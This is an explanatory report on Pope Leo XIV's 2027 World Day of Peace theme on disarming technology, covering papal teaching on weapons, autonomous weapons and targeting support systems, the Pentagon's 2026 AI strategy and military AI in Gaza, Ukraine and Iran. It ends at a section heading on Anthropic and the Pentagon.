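# Pope Leo XIV's "disarming technology" theme for the 2027 World Day of Peace

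## What the Vatican announced in August 2026

On 11 August 2026 the Vatican announced that Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, had chosen "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace. Politics as Preventive Responsibility" as the theme for the 2027 World Day of Peace. The Church observes this day of prayer for peace every 1 January, and the pope issues a written message on each year's theme. The 2027 observance will be the sixtieth. The announcement came from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions such as peace, poverty and migration.

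The Holy See Press Office's *Press Release from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (2026) is only three sentences long in English. The first gives only the date and the theme. In the second, the dicastery explains that Leo wants to draw attention to the moral responsibility of people who serve "in the public sphere", and that he urges everyone to uphold human dignity and help build peace, beginning with "disarming technology". In the third, Leo warns of the risks of "entrusting military decisions to artificial intelligence" and asks the international community for "shared agreements" that can safeguard human responsibility and humanitarian principles where lives and peaceful coexistence are at stake. That sentence also quotes the statement that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable" from *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on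 AI and the human person that Leo published in May 2026.

The original is in Italian, and the Holy See Press Office (2026) published it with six translations in that day's bulletin. Where the English has "public sphere", the Italian has *ambito politico*, the political sphere. The Italian is narrower, since "public sphere" could include judges, civil servants or broadcasters, and it fits better with a subtitle about politics. The dicastery's own English summary, Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *World Day of Peace 2027* (2026), also uses the narrower sense, referring to people who exercise "political leadership". The title differs too. The Italian uses *tecnica*, which can mean technique or technical know-how as well as machines. The French, German and Polish versions keep a related word, while the English, Spanish and Portuguese use "technology". No version has "artificial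 intelligence" in the title, though it would be a mistake to read much into this wording.

The release also does not define "disarming technology" or "preventive responsibility", and it does not name any weapon, country, company or treaty.

### What reporters added

In its three-sentence announcement, the dicastery set out what Leo wished to draw attention to and what he was appealing for. It made no promise about what the message would contain, and nobody outside the Vatican had seen the document. Because the announcement was so short, reporters filled the gaps. Mares (2026), in *Vatican announces ‘disarming technology’ will be theme of next World Day*, wrote for the American agency OSV News that the message "will contain" a warning about entrusting military decisions to AI, and she may well be right.

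Other outlets read the theme through the encyclical. Di Bussolo and Gussie (2026), in *60th World Day of Peace theme*, a report for the Vatican's news service, gave the announcement a few paragraphs and then turned to Leo's 25 May speech presenting *Magnifica humanitas*, in which he said that AI "must be disarmed". ICN, a British Catholic news site, ran the same material in *60th World Day of Peace theme* (2026) and put those words straight after the colon in its headline, where a hurried reader would take them for the theme itself. Crux (2026), a Catholic news outlet, quoted passages from the encyclical about economic and cognitive competition as well as military competition. Catholic World Report's headline, *Pope chooses theme on AI and war for World Day of Peace* (2026), linked AI only to war. These are all sensible guesses, given that the dicastery quoted the encyclical, but they differ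 on whether the message will be about weapons or about the whole race to build powerful AI.

The August 2026 announcement may omit important parts of the 2027 message, as happened the year before. In August 2025, the Holy See Press Office's *Press Release of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (2025) described the 2026 theme as a call for a peace that is "unarmed" and "disarming", without mentioning AI or military budgets. The message that followed in December discussed both, in the passages most relevant to this report. According to Catholic News Service's *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope* (2025), Leo cited world military spending of $2,718 billion in 2024 and criticised political and military leaders for delegating decisions about life and death to machines. No text of the 2027 message had surfaced by early December 2026.

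### The World Day of Peace

Pope Paul VI started the World Day of Peace with a letter dated 8 December 1967, and the day was first observed on 1 January 1968. In the letter, *For the Observance of a Day of Peace*, Paul VI (1967) addressed "all men of good will" and asked them to repeat the day every year. He did not want it to be exclusively Catholic. He wrote that the Church simply wished to "launch the idea", and he hoped others would adopt it as their own. He did not change the Church's calendar, in which 1 January was already a feast of Mary.

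The dangers he had in mind included selfishness between nations, the violence of peoples driven to despair, "frightful weapons of extermination", and the belief that only deterrence and killing can settle disputes between states. He wanted the day to lend prestige to the international organisations that work for peace. He also wrote that "Peace is not pacifism", and he hoped the day would not excuse people who feared having to risk their lives in defence of justice.

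The Vatican has followed a fairly regular timetable in recent years. The dicastery announced the theme for 2026 on 26 August 2025, and the message came out on 18 December at a press conference (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference to present the Message for the World Day of Peace*, 2025). Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the dicastery, spoke first, followed by a philosopher of law, a parish priest from Bosnia who had been held by soldiers in a prison camp as a child, and the daughter of the Italian politician Aldo Moro. If the Vatican keeps to this pattern, the message for 2027 will appear in mid-December 2026.

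The pope then gives signed copies of the message to visiting heads of state through the year, and Vatican ambassadors pass it to government leaders in the countries where they serve, according to Catholic News Service. The message could reach many governments this way, since the Vatican has diplomatic relations with 184 states, plus the European Union and the Order of Malta, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026).

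The message ranks below an encyclical as teaching. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents that popes regularly issue, and Crux remarked that no pope had treated AI in "so significant" a teaching document before *Magnifica humanitas*. The Holy See's website lists peace messages in a separate series, *Messages World Day of Peace*, alongside those for the World Day of the Sick and World Mission Day. Catholic teaching asks believers to weigh a papal statement partly by the kind of document it appears in and how often popes repeat the point. A peace message that restates an encyclical can therefore draw on the encyclical's authority, while one that went beyond it would have less support. Neither kind of document imposes legal duties on governments.

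### The Holy See as a diplomatic actor

News reports use "the Vatican" loosely. The body that conducts diplomacy is the Holy See, the pope's government of the Church. It has its own legal personality, separate from Vatican City State, the small territory around St Peter's. UN News' *Diplomacy of the conscience* describes the Holy See as the pope's international sovereignty and Vatican City State as the property that ensures it.

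The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), its diplomats may speak in the general debate, reply to other delegations and circulate official documents, but they may not vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See's lack of full membership is partly its own choice. Archbishop Bernardito Auza, then its representative in New York, told UN News that John Paul II had decided against full membership in 2004 so that the Holy See could stay neutral.

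The Holy See can join treaties as states do, and it is a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main disarmament treaties and the Geneva Conventions. When a pope appeals for international agreements on weapons, he has diplomats who can argue for them in negotiations, although he has no army that those agreements would much affect.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting support systems

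The phrase "entrusting military decisions to artificial intelligence" could cover two quite different kinds of machine.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The weapon's software compares sensor readings with a target profile, a general description of what to hit, and the weapon strikes when they match. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*.

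An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons. Diplomats worry that AI could let autonomous weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and hunt individual people.

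A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. It may flag a suspicious building in a large set of images, forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend a course of action. The weapon and the decision to fire it remain separate from the software. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by their place in the targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces set goals, list targets, carry out attacks and assess the results. Autonomous weapons act only during the attack, while support systems can shape the goals and target lists long before it. Much of the recent interest in support systems comes from reports of their use by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in Russia's war in Ukraine.

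Suppose the software mistakes a farmer's pickup truck for a military vehicle. An autonomous weapon can strike the truck immediately, without anyone looking at it first. In a support system, the truck appears on an analyst's screen as a suggested target, and the farmer is harmed only if somebody accepts the suggestion. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk from a false identification as direct in an autonomous weapon and indirect in a support system.

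The indirect risk may be as large as the direct one, or larger. People tend to trust computer output, a habit researchers call automation bias, and an analyst with a long list and little time can end up approving items passively. The distinction can also blur because an operator may supervise an autonomous weapon and keep the power to override it.

### Human control, the laws of war and binding rules

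People usually describe what they fear losing here as human control, but there is no agreement on how much a person must know about the target, how long they must have to decide, or whether they must be able to stop the attack. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, asks for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and argues that AI-driven targeting also threatens legal rules built around moments of real human decision. The word "meaningful" matters because an analyst who clicks "approve" after a few seconds is formally in charge, yet may have less say over what happens than an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes with a working off switch.

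The dicastery used a different term in its press release, "human responsibility". A court can hold a commander responsible for a strike that nobody controlled, so rules that required only human responsibility could still allow weapons a good deal of autonomy.

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, whoever started them. Three of its requirements matter most in this debate. Distinction means telling civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. All three apply when an army uses AI, and the ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. The open question is how far a commander may rely on a machine to meet these duties.

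Many who want new rules want a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A political declaration, such as the one the United States launched in 2023 on the military use of AI, creates no legal duties. In August 2026, the month of Leo's announcement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a binding instrument. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and those that target human beings. One route would be a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. The ICRC pressed for such a protocol in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development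 of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Leo's "shared agreements" could mean a protocol like this or something much weaker.

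## Papal teaching on weapons and machines, 1963 to early 2025

Popes have asked governments for agreements on weapons since the start of the nuclear age, and much of the Vatican's teaching on military AI began as teaching about the atomic bomb. But the main objection to autonomous weapons came from the Holy See's diplomats, who developed it in Geneva from 2013 onwards. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, later adopted it.

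### Nuclear deterrence

In the encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, issued six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII (1963) described an arms race that could continue even if nobody wanted a war. People believed that only an equal balance of arms could keep the peace, so whenever one country added to its arsenal, its rivals did too. John XXIII was willing to believe governments that said they armed only to deter an attack, and he accepted that nuclear weapons did deter, but he feared that a war could still start through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance". He wanted all sides to cut their stockpiles at the same time, ban nuclear weapons and agree on a way to check on one another. He thought none of this would work unless disarmament reached "men's very souls", meaning that countries would have to rely on mutual trust instead of equal arsenals.

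In the Vatican's English translation of *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII wrote that in the atomic age "it no longer makes sense" to think of war as a fit way to put right an injustice. The Latin, *alienum a ratione* ("foreign to reason"), is stronger. *Peace is more than the absence of war* (2023), an article in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, treats this as the encyclical's main point and contrasts it with the older teaching that permitted war in self-defence. That probably overstates the break, because going to war to right a wrong is different from fighting off an invasion, and later Vatican documents, including the 2025 note on AI, still recognise a right to self-defence.

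John XXIII did not settle what a government may do with its nuclear weapons until others disarm. The Second Vatican Council, the meeting of the world's bishops that ended in 1965, granted that deterrence gave "peace of a sort" but denied that it was a true path to peace, according to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*. John Paul II gave a clearer answer to a UN session on disarmament in his 1982 *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*. He wrote that under the conditions of the time, deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself.

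John Paul II's reasons were practical. The world lacked the authority above states that John XXIII had hoped for, so negotiation was the only realistic protection against war, and it takes time. He knew that governments could abuse the concession. He quoted Paul VI's observation that each side seeks a margin of superiority for fear of falling behind, which turns a search for balance into a race. He also warned against merely counting weapons, because new technology keeps improving them. This warning is probably the closest the Cold War texts come to the later argument about AI.

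Francis withdrew the concession in November 2017. He condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" at a Vatican conference whose audience included NATO representatives and diplomats from nuclear-armed countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pope Francis says nuclear deterrence only provides a false sense of security* (2017). In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, Francis (2017) pointed to the humanitarian and environmental damage from any use of nuclear weapons, the risk of accidental detonation, and the climate of fear the weapons create.

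Francis did not mention the 1982 message or explain why he was departing from it. He probably thought its condition was no longer being met. John Paul II had tolerated deterrence as a stage on the way to disarmament, and thirty-five years later Francis saw an arms race that "continues unabated". A majority of UN members had also just voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, a vote that Francis called historic. Nuclear technology was spreading to more states, which made a stable balance between two blocs harder to imagine.

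At the UN in autumn 2024, the Holy See's diplomats went further than any of these popes had by calling belief in the deterrent value of weapons "illusory". John XXIII, by contrast, had accepted that nuclear weapons deter. In the same speech, the diplomats asked for rules on AI weapons.

### Autonomous weapons at the CCW

The Holy See raised autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2013, before states there had agreed to hold talks on them. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, spoke mostly about drones in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), but he also argued that an automated system depends on its programming and has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong. Almost all later statements have rested on that claim. He added that keeping a person in the process is not enough by itself, because that person also needs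 training, good information and enough time to make a sound decision. This applies directly to targeting support systems, but the statements that followed dealt mainly with autonomous weapons.

Experts met for the first CCW discussions on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Tomasi asked whether well-programmed machines could replace humans in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no" (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). He held this view even if a weapon could be built to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality, because no human would take a meaningful part in the decision to kill.

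This objection differs from the one against nuclear weapons. Popes condemned the bomb mainly because it kills enormous numbers of people, most of them civilians. That criticism would not apply to a robot that reliably hit only enemy soldiers, but Tomasi wanted to rule out such a robot too. He appealed to human compassion and to studies suggesting that soldiers are reluctant to kill. Frightened or vengeful soldiers also commit atrocities, and Tomasi conceded that people apply their better qualities imperfectly in battle. His case therefore rests more on a belief that only humans should make such decisions than on a claim that they behave better than machines.

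Other parts of his case did follow the nuclear teaching. He answered the argument that someone else will build these weapons if we don't by saying that military inventions bring only a temporary advantage, because rivals copy them. He worried that leaders would go to war more readily if they had no casualties of their own to explain at home. He also urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had done with the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. He recommended "a reasonable attitude of prevention" more than twelve years before the word "preventive" appeared in Leo's theme.

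In April 2015 Tomasi gave a longer list of objections, which Vatican Radio (2015) published in full. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, the people who sent it could blame a bug or a broken communications link, and this chance of escaping blame might make such weapons more attractive. Nobody could guarantee that a complex program would never do something its user had forbidden. Moral judgement also depends on intention. Under the principle of double effect, for example, an action with good and bad results can be permissible only if the person intends the good ones, and Tomasi did not see how intention could be translated into robotic terms.

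He then gave a more careful definition of the weapons he wanted to ban than the Holy See often has since. He said that states should prohibit lethal weapons that escape effective human control, and that autonomy itself was not the main problem. Under that definition, a navy could keep an automatic system for shooting down missiles if its crew effectively controlled it.

Two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, explicitly compared robotic weapons to nuclear ones. In their editorial for *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021), they wrote that atomic weapons "should serve as a warning", and they expected a race in robotic weapons to be faster than the nuclear one and much harder to control. They also rejected the hope that robots would fight only each other and spare people, arguing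 that armies look for an enemy's weak point, which is always human life. Like Tomasi, they did not object to every armed robot but focused on those that act without human supervision.

Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, argued from international law. He asked how autonomous weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", according to McIntyre in Catholic News Service. Those words come from the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which people in war keep some protection even where no treaty covers their case. *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the legal scholar Diego Mauri, assesses the Holy See's call for a ban in light of this clause. The clause lets the Holy See present a moral objection as a legal one, although governments that want these weapons can dispute what the public conscience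 requires.

By December 2021 the experts had been discussing the subject for seven years. The Holy See was disappointed at how little they had done to start treaty negotiations, according to Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. It submitted a working paper, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", to that month's review conference, where CCW members take stock of the treaty. Its diplomats later cited this paper for the claim that no set of algorithms, however complex, can replicate human moral judgement.

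Their warnings also increasingly concerned weapons already in use. In 2023 the Holy See's representative in Geneva, Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, said such technologies were spreading and being used more in conflicts, according to *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales. That September Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, asked world leaders at the UN to start talks on a legally binding pact and to observe a moratorium until the talks concluded, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

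### The 2024 peace message

Francis chose AI as the subject of his World Day of Peace message for 1 January 2024, and Leo chose "disarming technology" for the same day three years later. *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023) is mostly about civilian life and discusses weapons in only two paragraphs, in the sixth of its eight parts.

In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis praised science and technology as products of God-given intelligence, but he denied that they are neutral, because the people who design and fund them build in their own aims. He warned of chatbots that state falsehoods convincingly, disinformation, election interference, surveillance, and software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum. He feared that automation would enrich a few people and impoverish many. He also worried about a "technological dictatorship", in which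 people try to overcome every limit and end up losing control of themselves. He called for teaching young people to think critically about what they find online.

Francis included all of this in a peace message because he thought injustice and mistrust lead to conflict. The link is plausible for disinformation and less obvious for mortgage applications, though he argued that systematic errors in such decisions could multiply and cause wider social inequality.

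Francis wrote that people who fight by remote control see less of the devastation they cause and feel less responsible for it. He said autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects", because moral judgement cannot be reduced to a program, and concluded that people must keep "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. He also worried that terrorists might get hold of advanced weapons. Francis was more cautious in this message than his diplomats had been. He did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although Tomasi had asked for one in 2015 and Gallagher had requested a moratorium less than three months before the message.

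Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty on AI in general, regulating its development and use "in its many forms". He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he asked that poor and powerless people have a voice in the debate. He did not say what it should forbid or who should enforce it. A single treaty this broad would be hard to write because, as Francis noted, scientists have no single definition of AI, which he called "a galaxy of different realities". States have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons either, though that would be a much smaller task.

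The 2024 theme named AI without saying what anyone should do about it, while the 2027 title names a task, disarming technology, and makes politics responsible for acting early. Francis had addressed developers, teachers and users as well as governments. The August 2026 press release is also narrower, since military decisions are the only use of AI it mentions, and its "shared agreements" are vaguer than the binding treaty Francis requested.

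### The G7 address and the calls for a moratorium

In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, speaking at a session on AI at Italy's invitation (Orlandi (2024), *Pope attends G7 summit in historic first, warns of dangers of AI*). Speakers had limited time, so he read only part of his text, but all of it entered the official record, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*).

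In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) said that a machine can choose but only a human being can decide, a distinction the Holy See has used in Geneva ever since. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision requires practical wisdom, and an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. If a drone's software compares three trucks and selects the one most likely to be carrying soldiers, it makes a choice in Francis's terms, but whether to kill those soldiers at all, when they may be retreating or about to surrender, is a decision for a human being.

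He drew a firmer conclusion from this than he had six months before. He asked governments to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", beginning with greater human control. He added that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

That sentence fits awkwardly with the distinction he had just drawn, that machines choose and humans decide. The distinction seems to allow a machine to choose a target once a person has decided to attack. Read literally, the sentence rules that out, which would make his position stricter than Tomasi's in 2015. The distinction also depends heavily on how one defines a decision. Someone who thinks a machine's choices would kill fewer civilians could grant that it never really decides anything and still want to use it. Leo returned to the question in *Magnifica humanitas*, and the Holy See produced a new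 position paper on these weapons in 2026.

Francis ended by saying that everyone should use AI well, but that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions in which people can. This was much closer to the subtitle of the 2027 theme than his peace message had been. That April, his diplomats had similarly told a UN disarmament meeting that states should regulate emerging technologies "in a preventative manner" (Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024)).

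On 26 August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who had succeeded Nwachukwu in Geneva, quoted the pope's appeal from the G7 address to the CCW's expert group (*Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024). He asked for a binding instrument and, until states agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons. He repeated Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. He also welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the chair's draft, but wanted states to clarify the terms. Catholic News World published the full text in *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024).

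That autumn, Holy See diplomats in New York backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or oversight". Under that wording, an officer watching a screen might count as oversight even if the weapon picked its own targets.

### *Antiqua et nova*

*Antiqua et Nova*, the longest Vatican document on AI before Leo's election, came out in January 2025, three months before Francis died. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and the other for culture and education, issued the note with Francis's approval. Only six of its 117 paragraphs discuss war, but they connect AI to the older teaching on weapons more directly than either of Francis's texts does.

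*Antiqua et nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, begins its discussion of war with the Second Vatican Council's teaching that peace is more than the absence of war or a balance of power between enemies. It argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. It also warns of a destabilising arms race, citing the Council's 1965 passages on modern weapons and the arms race. It adds little on the decision to kill, repeating Francis's statement that no machine should choose to take a human life and his call for a ban on such weapons.

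The Vatican departments describe a larger danger than Francis does. They write that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and they mention some AI researchers' concern that such technology could threaten humanity's survival. The Council had called for an evaluation of war "with an entirely new attitude" in response to weapons of mass destruction, and the departments apply that call to this technology.

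The note does not explain that small step, though a lot depends on it. Cheap autonomous weapons could well become weapons of mass destruction, since a few people might launch thousands of them at once without needing thousands of soldiers willing to fire. But a weapon built to hit a single vehicle is not indiscriminate just because no human picks the target. The teaching on nuclear weapons therefore fits swarms much better than single weapons. To argue against single weapons, the Vatican has to rely on Tomasi's argument about who makes the decision.

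The departments considered malicious people a more immediate worry than the theoretical risks of AI. They asked for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for all AI in armaments. That request is broad enough to cover targeting support systems, which armies were already using, but the note gives no guidance on how much time or information the person approving a target should have.

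## Pope Leo's first year and the growth of military AI, May 2025 to April 2026

Leo XIV spoke about peace on the night of his election and about AI two days later, but he did not connect the two in either speech. He connected them in December 2025, in his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace. By then armies were already using AI to find targets, and the Pentagon was about to order its commanders to use much more of it.

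### An "unarmed and disarming" peace

Leo XIV greeted the crowd in St Peter's Square on 8 May 2025 with the words "Peace be with you all" (*First “Urbi et Orbi” Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2025). He called this the peace of the risen Christ, "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". He did not mention weapons or technology.

The Vatican's publishing house later linked the phrase to Christian de Chergé, according to *Pope's first World Peace Day message draws from his first public greeting* (Wooden, 2025). De Chergé led a Trappist monastery at Tibhirine in Algeria and was one of nineteen Catholics who died violently there between 1993 and 1996, during a conflict between the government and Islamist rebels. The Church commemorates them on 8 May, the date of Leo's election.

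In the 2026 World Day of Peace theme, "disarming" describes the effect of peace on people. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026* (2025) explained that an unarmed peace does not rest on "fear, threats or weapons", while a disarming one can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create trust. Peace can be disarming in this sense without anyone giving up weapons. In the 2027 theme, by contrast, technology is the thing to be disarmed.

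On 10 May, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly with Leo XIII in mind (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV, 2025). Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the social effects of the first industrial revolution. Leo XIV believed the Church now faced "another industrial revolution", and that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour", but he did not list war among them. His interest in AI seems to have begun with the problems that had concerned Leo XIII, such as work and wages, and he had yet to connect it with his interest in peace.

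### The message for 1 January 2026

*Peace be with you all* (Leo XIV, 2025) is mostly a religious meditation on peace. Its only paragraph on AI comes at the end of the section "An unarmed peace", after a long criticism of rearmament. Leo wrote that governments justify higher military budgets as a response to outside threats, and that world military spending had risen by 9.4% in 2024, to 2.5% of global GDP. He objected to school programmes and media campaigns that teach people to think of security only in terms of arms. Nuclear deterrence, he wrote, bases relations between countries on "fear and domination by force". Just before discussing AI, he quoted the Second Vatican Council's warning that new weapons tempt their owners to commit atrocities.

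Leo wrote that the military use of AI had "worsened the tragedy of armed conflict". He thought that politicians and commanders were more and more inclined to "shirk responsibility" as they "delegated" to machines the choice of who lives and who dies, and he called this a "destructive betrayal" of the humanist principles that protect every civilisation. He also blamed "enormous concentrations of private economic and financial interests" for pushing states in this direction. He added that denouncing those interests would not be enough without also awakening people's consciences and critical thinking.

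Leo did not give an example of a machine making such a decision or name an army. He put the word "delegated" in quotation marks, perhaps because he doubted that anyone can really hand over such a decision. The wording could cover both an autonomous weapon that picks its own target and an officer who approves a computer's suggestions without reading them. Tomasi had warned in 2015 that commanders might blame a software fault for civilian deaths. Leo made a similar point but described the problem as already happening.

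In the message, Leo did not ask for a ban or a moratorium on autonomous weapons, although the Holy See's diplomats had been requesting both for years. Later in it, he quoted John XXIII on the need for "sincere, lasting, and beneficial treaties" and asked governments to strengthen international institutions, but he did not connect this to AI. Cardinal Czerny said at the launch that the message "puts an enormous part of the responsibility on ourselves", Catholic News Service reported, whereas the subtitle of the 2027 theme places that responsibility on politics.

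### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the Vatican published the message, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a six-page AI strategy memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", and elsewhere as an "AI arms race". He wanted to make American troops "more lethal and efficient" and to stay ahead of the country's adversaries.

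The strategy has seven projects, each with one leader who must report progress every month. Three of them bear directly on fighting:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
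- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Another project, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification rules among the possible barriers.

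Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" normally means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend, so Hegseth was prepared to field systems that sometimes would not do so. A defender of the memo could answer that a slow army also gets people killed, and that a rival with better AI might win a war before the more careful side finished testing. In 1963, John XXIII described governments reasoning this way about nuclear weapons.

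In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefined responsible AI for the department. He wanted models free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Defense One (2026) listed responsible AI among the "blockers" the strategy aims to remove, which goes a little beyond the text, since Hegseth kept the term but dropped most of its usual meaning.

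The memo's only limit on how the military uses a model is the law, and the Geneva talks have shown that states disagree on what the law requires of autonomous weapons. The memo does not order anyone to let machines decide whom to kill, but its unclassified part sets no minimum for what a person must know or decide before a weapon fires.

### AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Leo's claim that leaders were delegating life-and-death decisions is easier to assess by looking at particular systems. The public evidence about these systems is uneven, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the systems' reputation.

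The fullest account of military AI in Gaza concerns its use in selecting targets. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. People still approved the strikes and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. But some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

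The Israeli military disputed this, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to check their account against the program's records. The two sides agree that such software existed and that people had the final say, but they disagree about how much those people checked. If the officers are right, Leo's phrase about shirking responsibility describes what happened in Gaza fairly well, even though no machine fired on its own.

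In Ukraine, AI can steer a drone in the last seconds of its flight. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio links, so pilots often lose control of a drone just before it hits. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for a Washington research institute, Bondar (2025) describes software that lets the pilot pick a target on the screen, after which the drone locks on and steers itself the rest of the way. Bondar reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

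A person still chooses the target in that arrangement, so most of these drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a child walks into view after the link has gone. Evidence for drones that find their own targets is thinner. Hambling (2023), in New Scientist, reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale. Saker was describing its own product, and Bondar's study still treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration.

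Of these conflicts, the Iran war, which was under way by April 2026, has the least public information about how AI was used. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's position that humans make the final decisions. That position covers who approves a strike, but not whether the officer spends an hour or 20 seconds on each target. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office describes one of its main battlefield programs, the Maven Smart System, as combining sensor data to detect objects in real time, but does not say where the military has used it.

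In the cases with the clearest evidence, machines narrowed down what people looked at or finished attacks that people had begun. Leo's word "delegated" fits these cases only loosely. There is much less public evidence of machines choosing victims on their own, which his diplomats in Geneva had mainly been trying to prevent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

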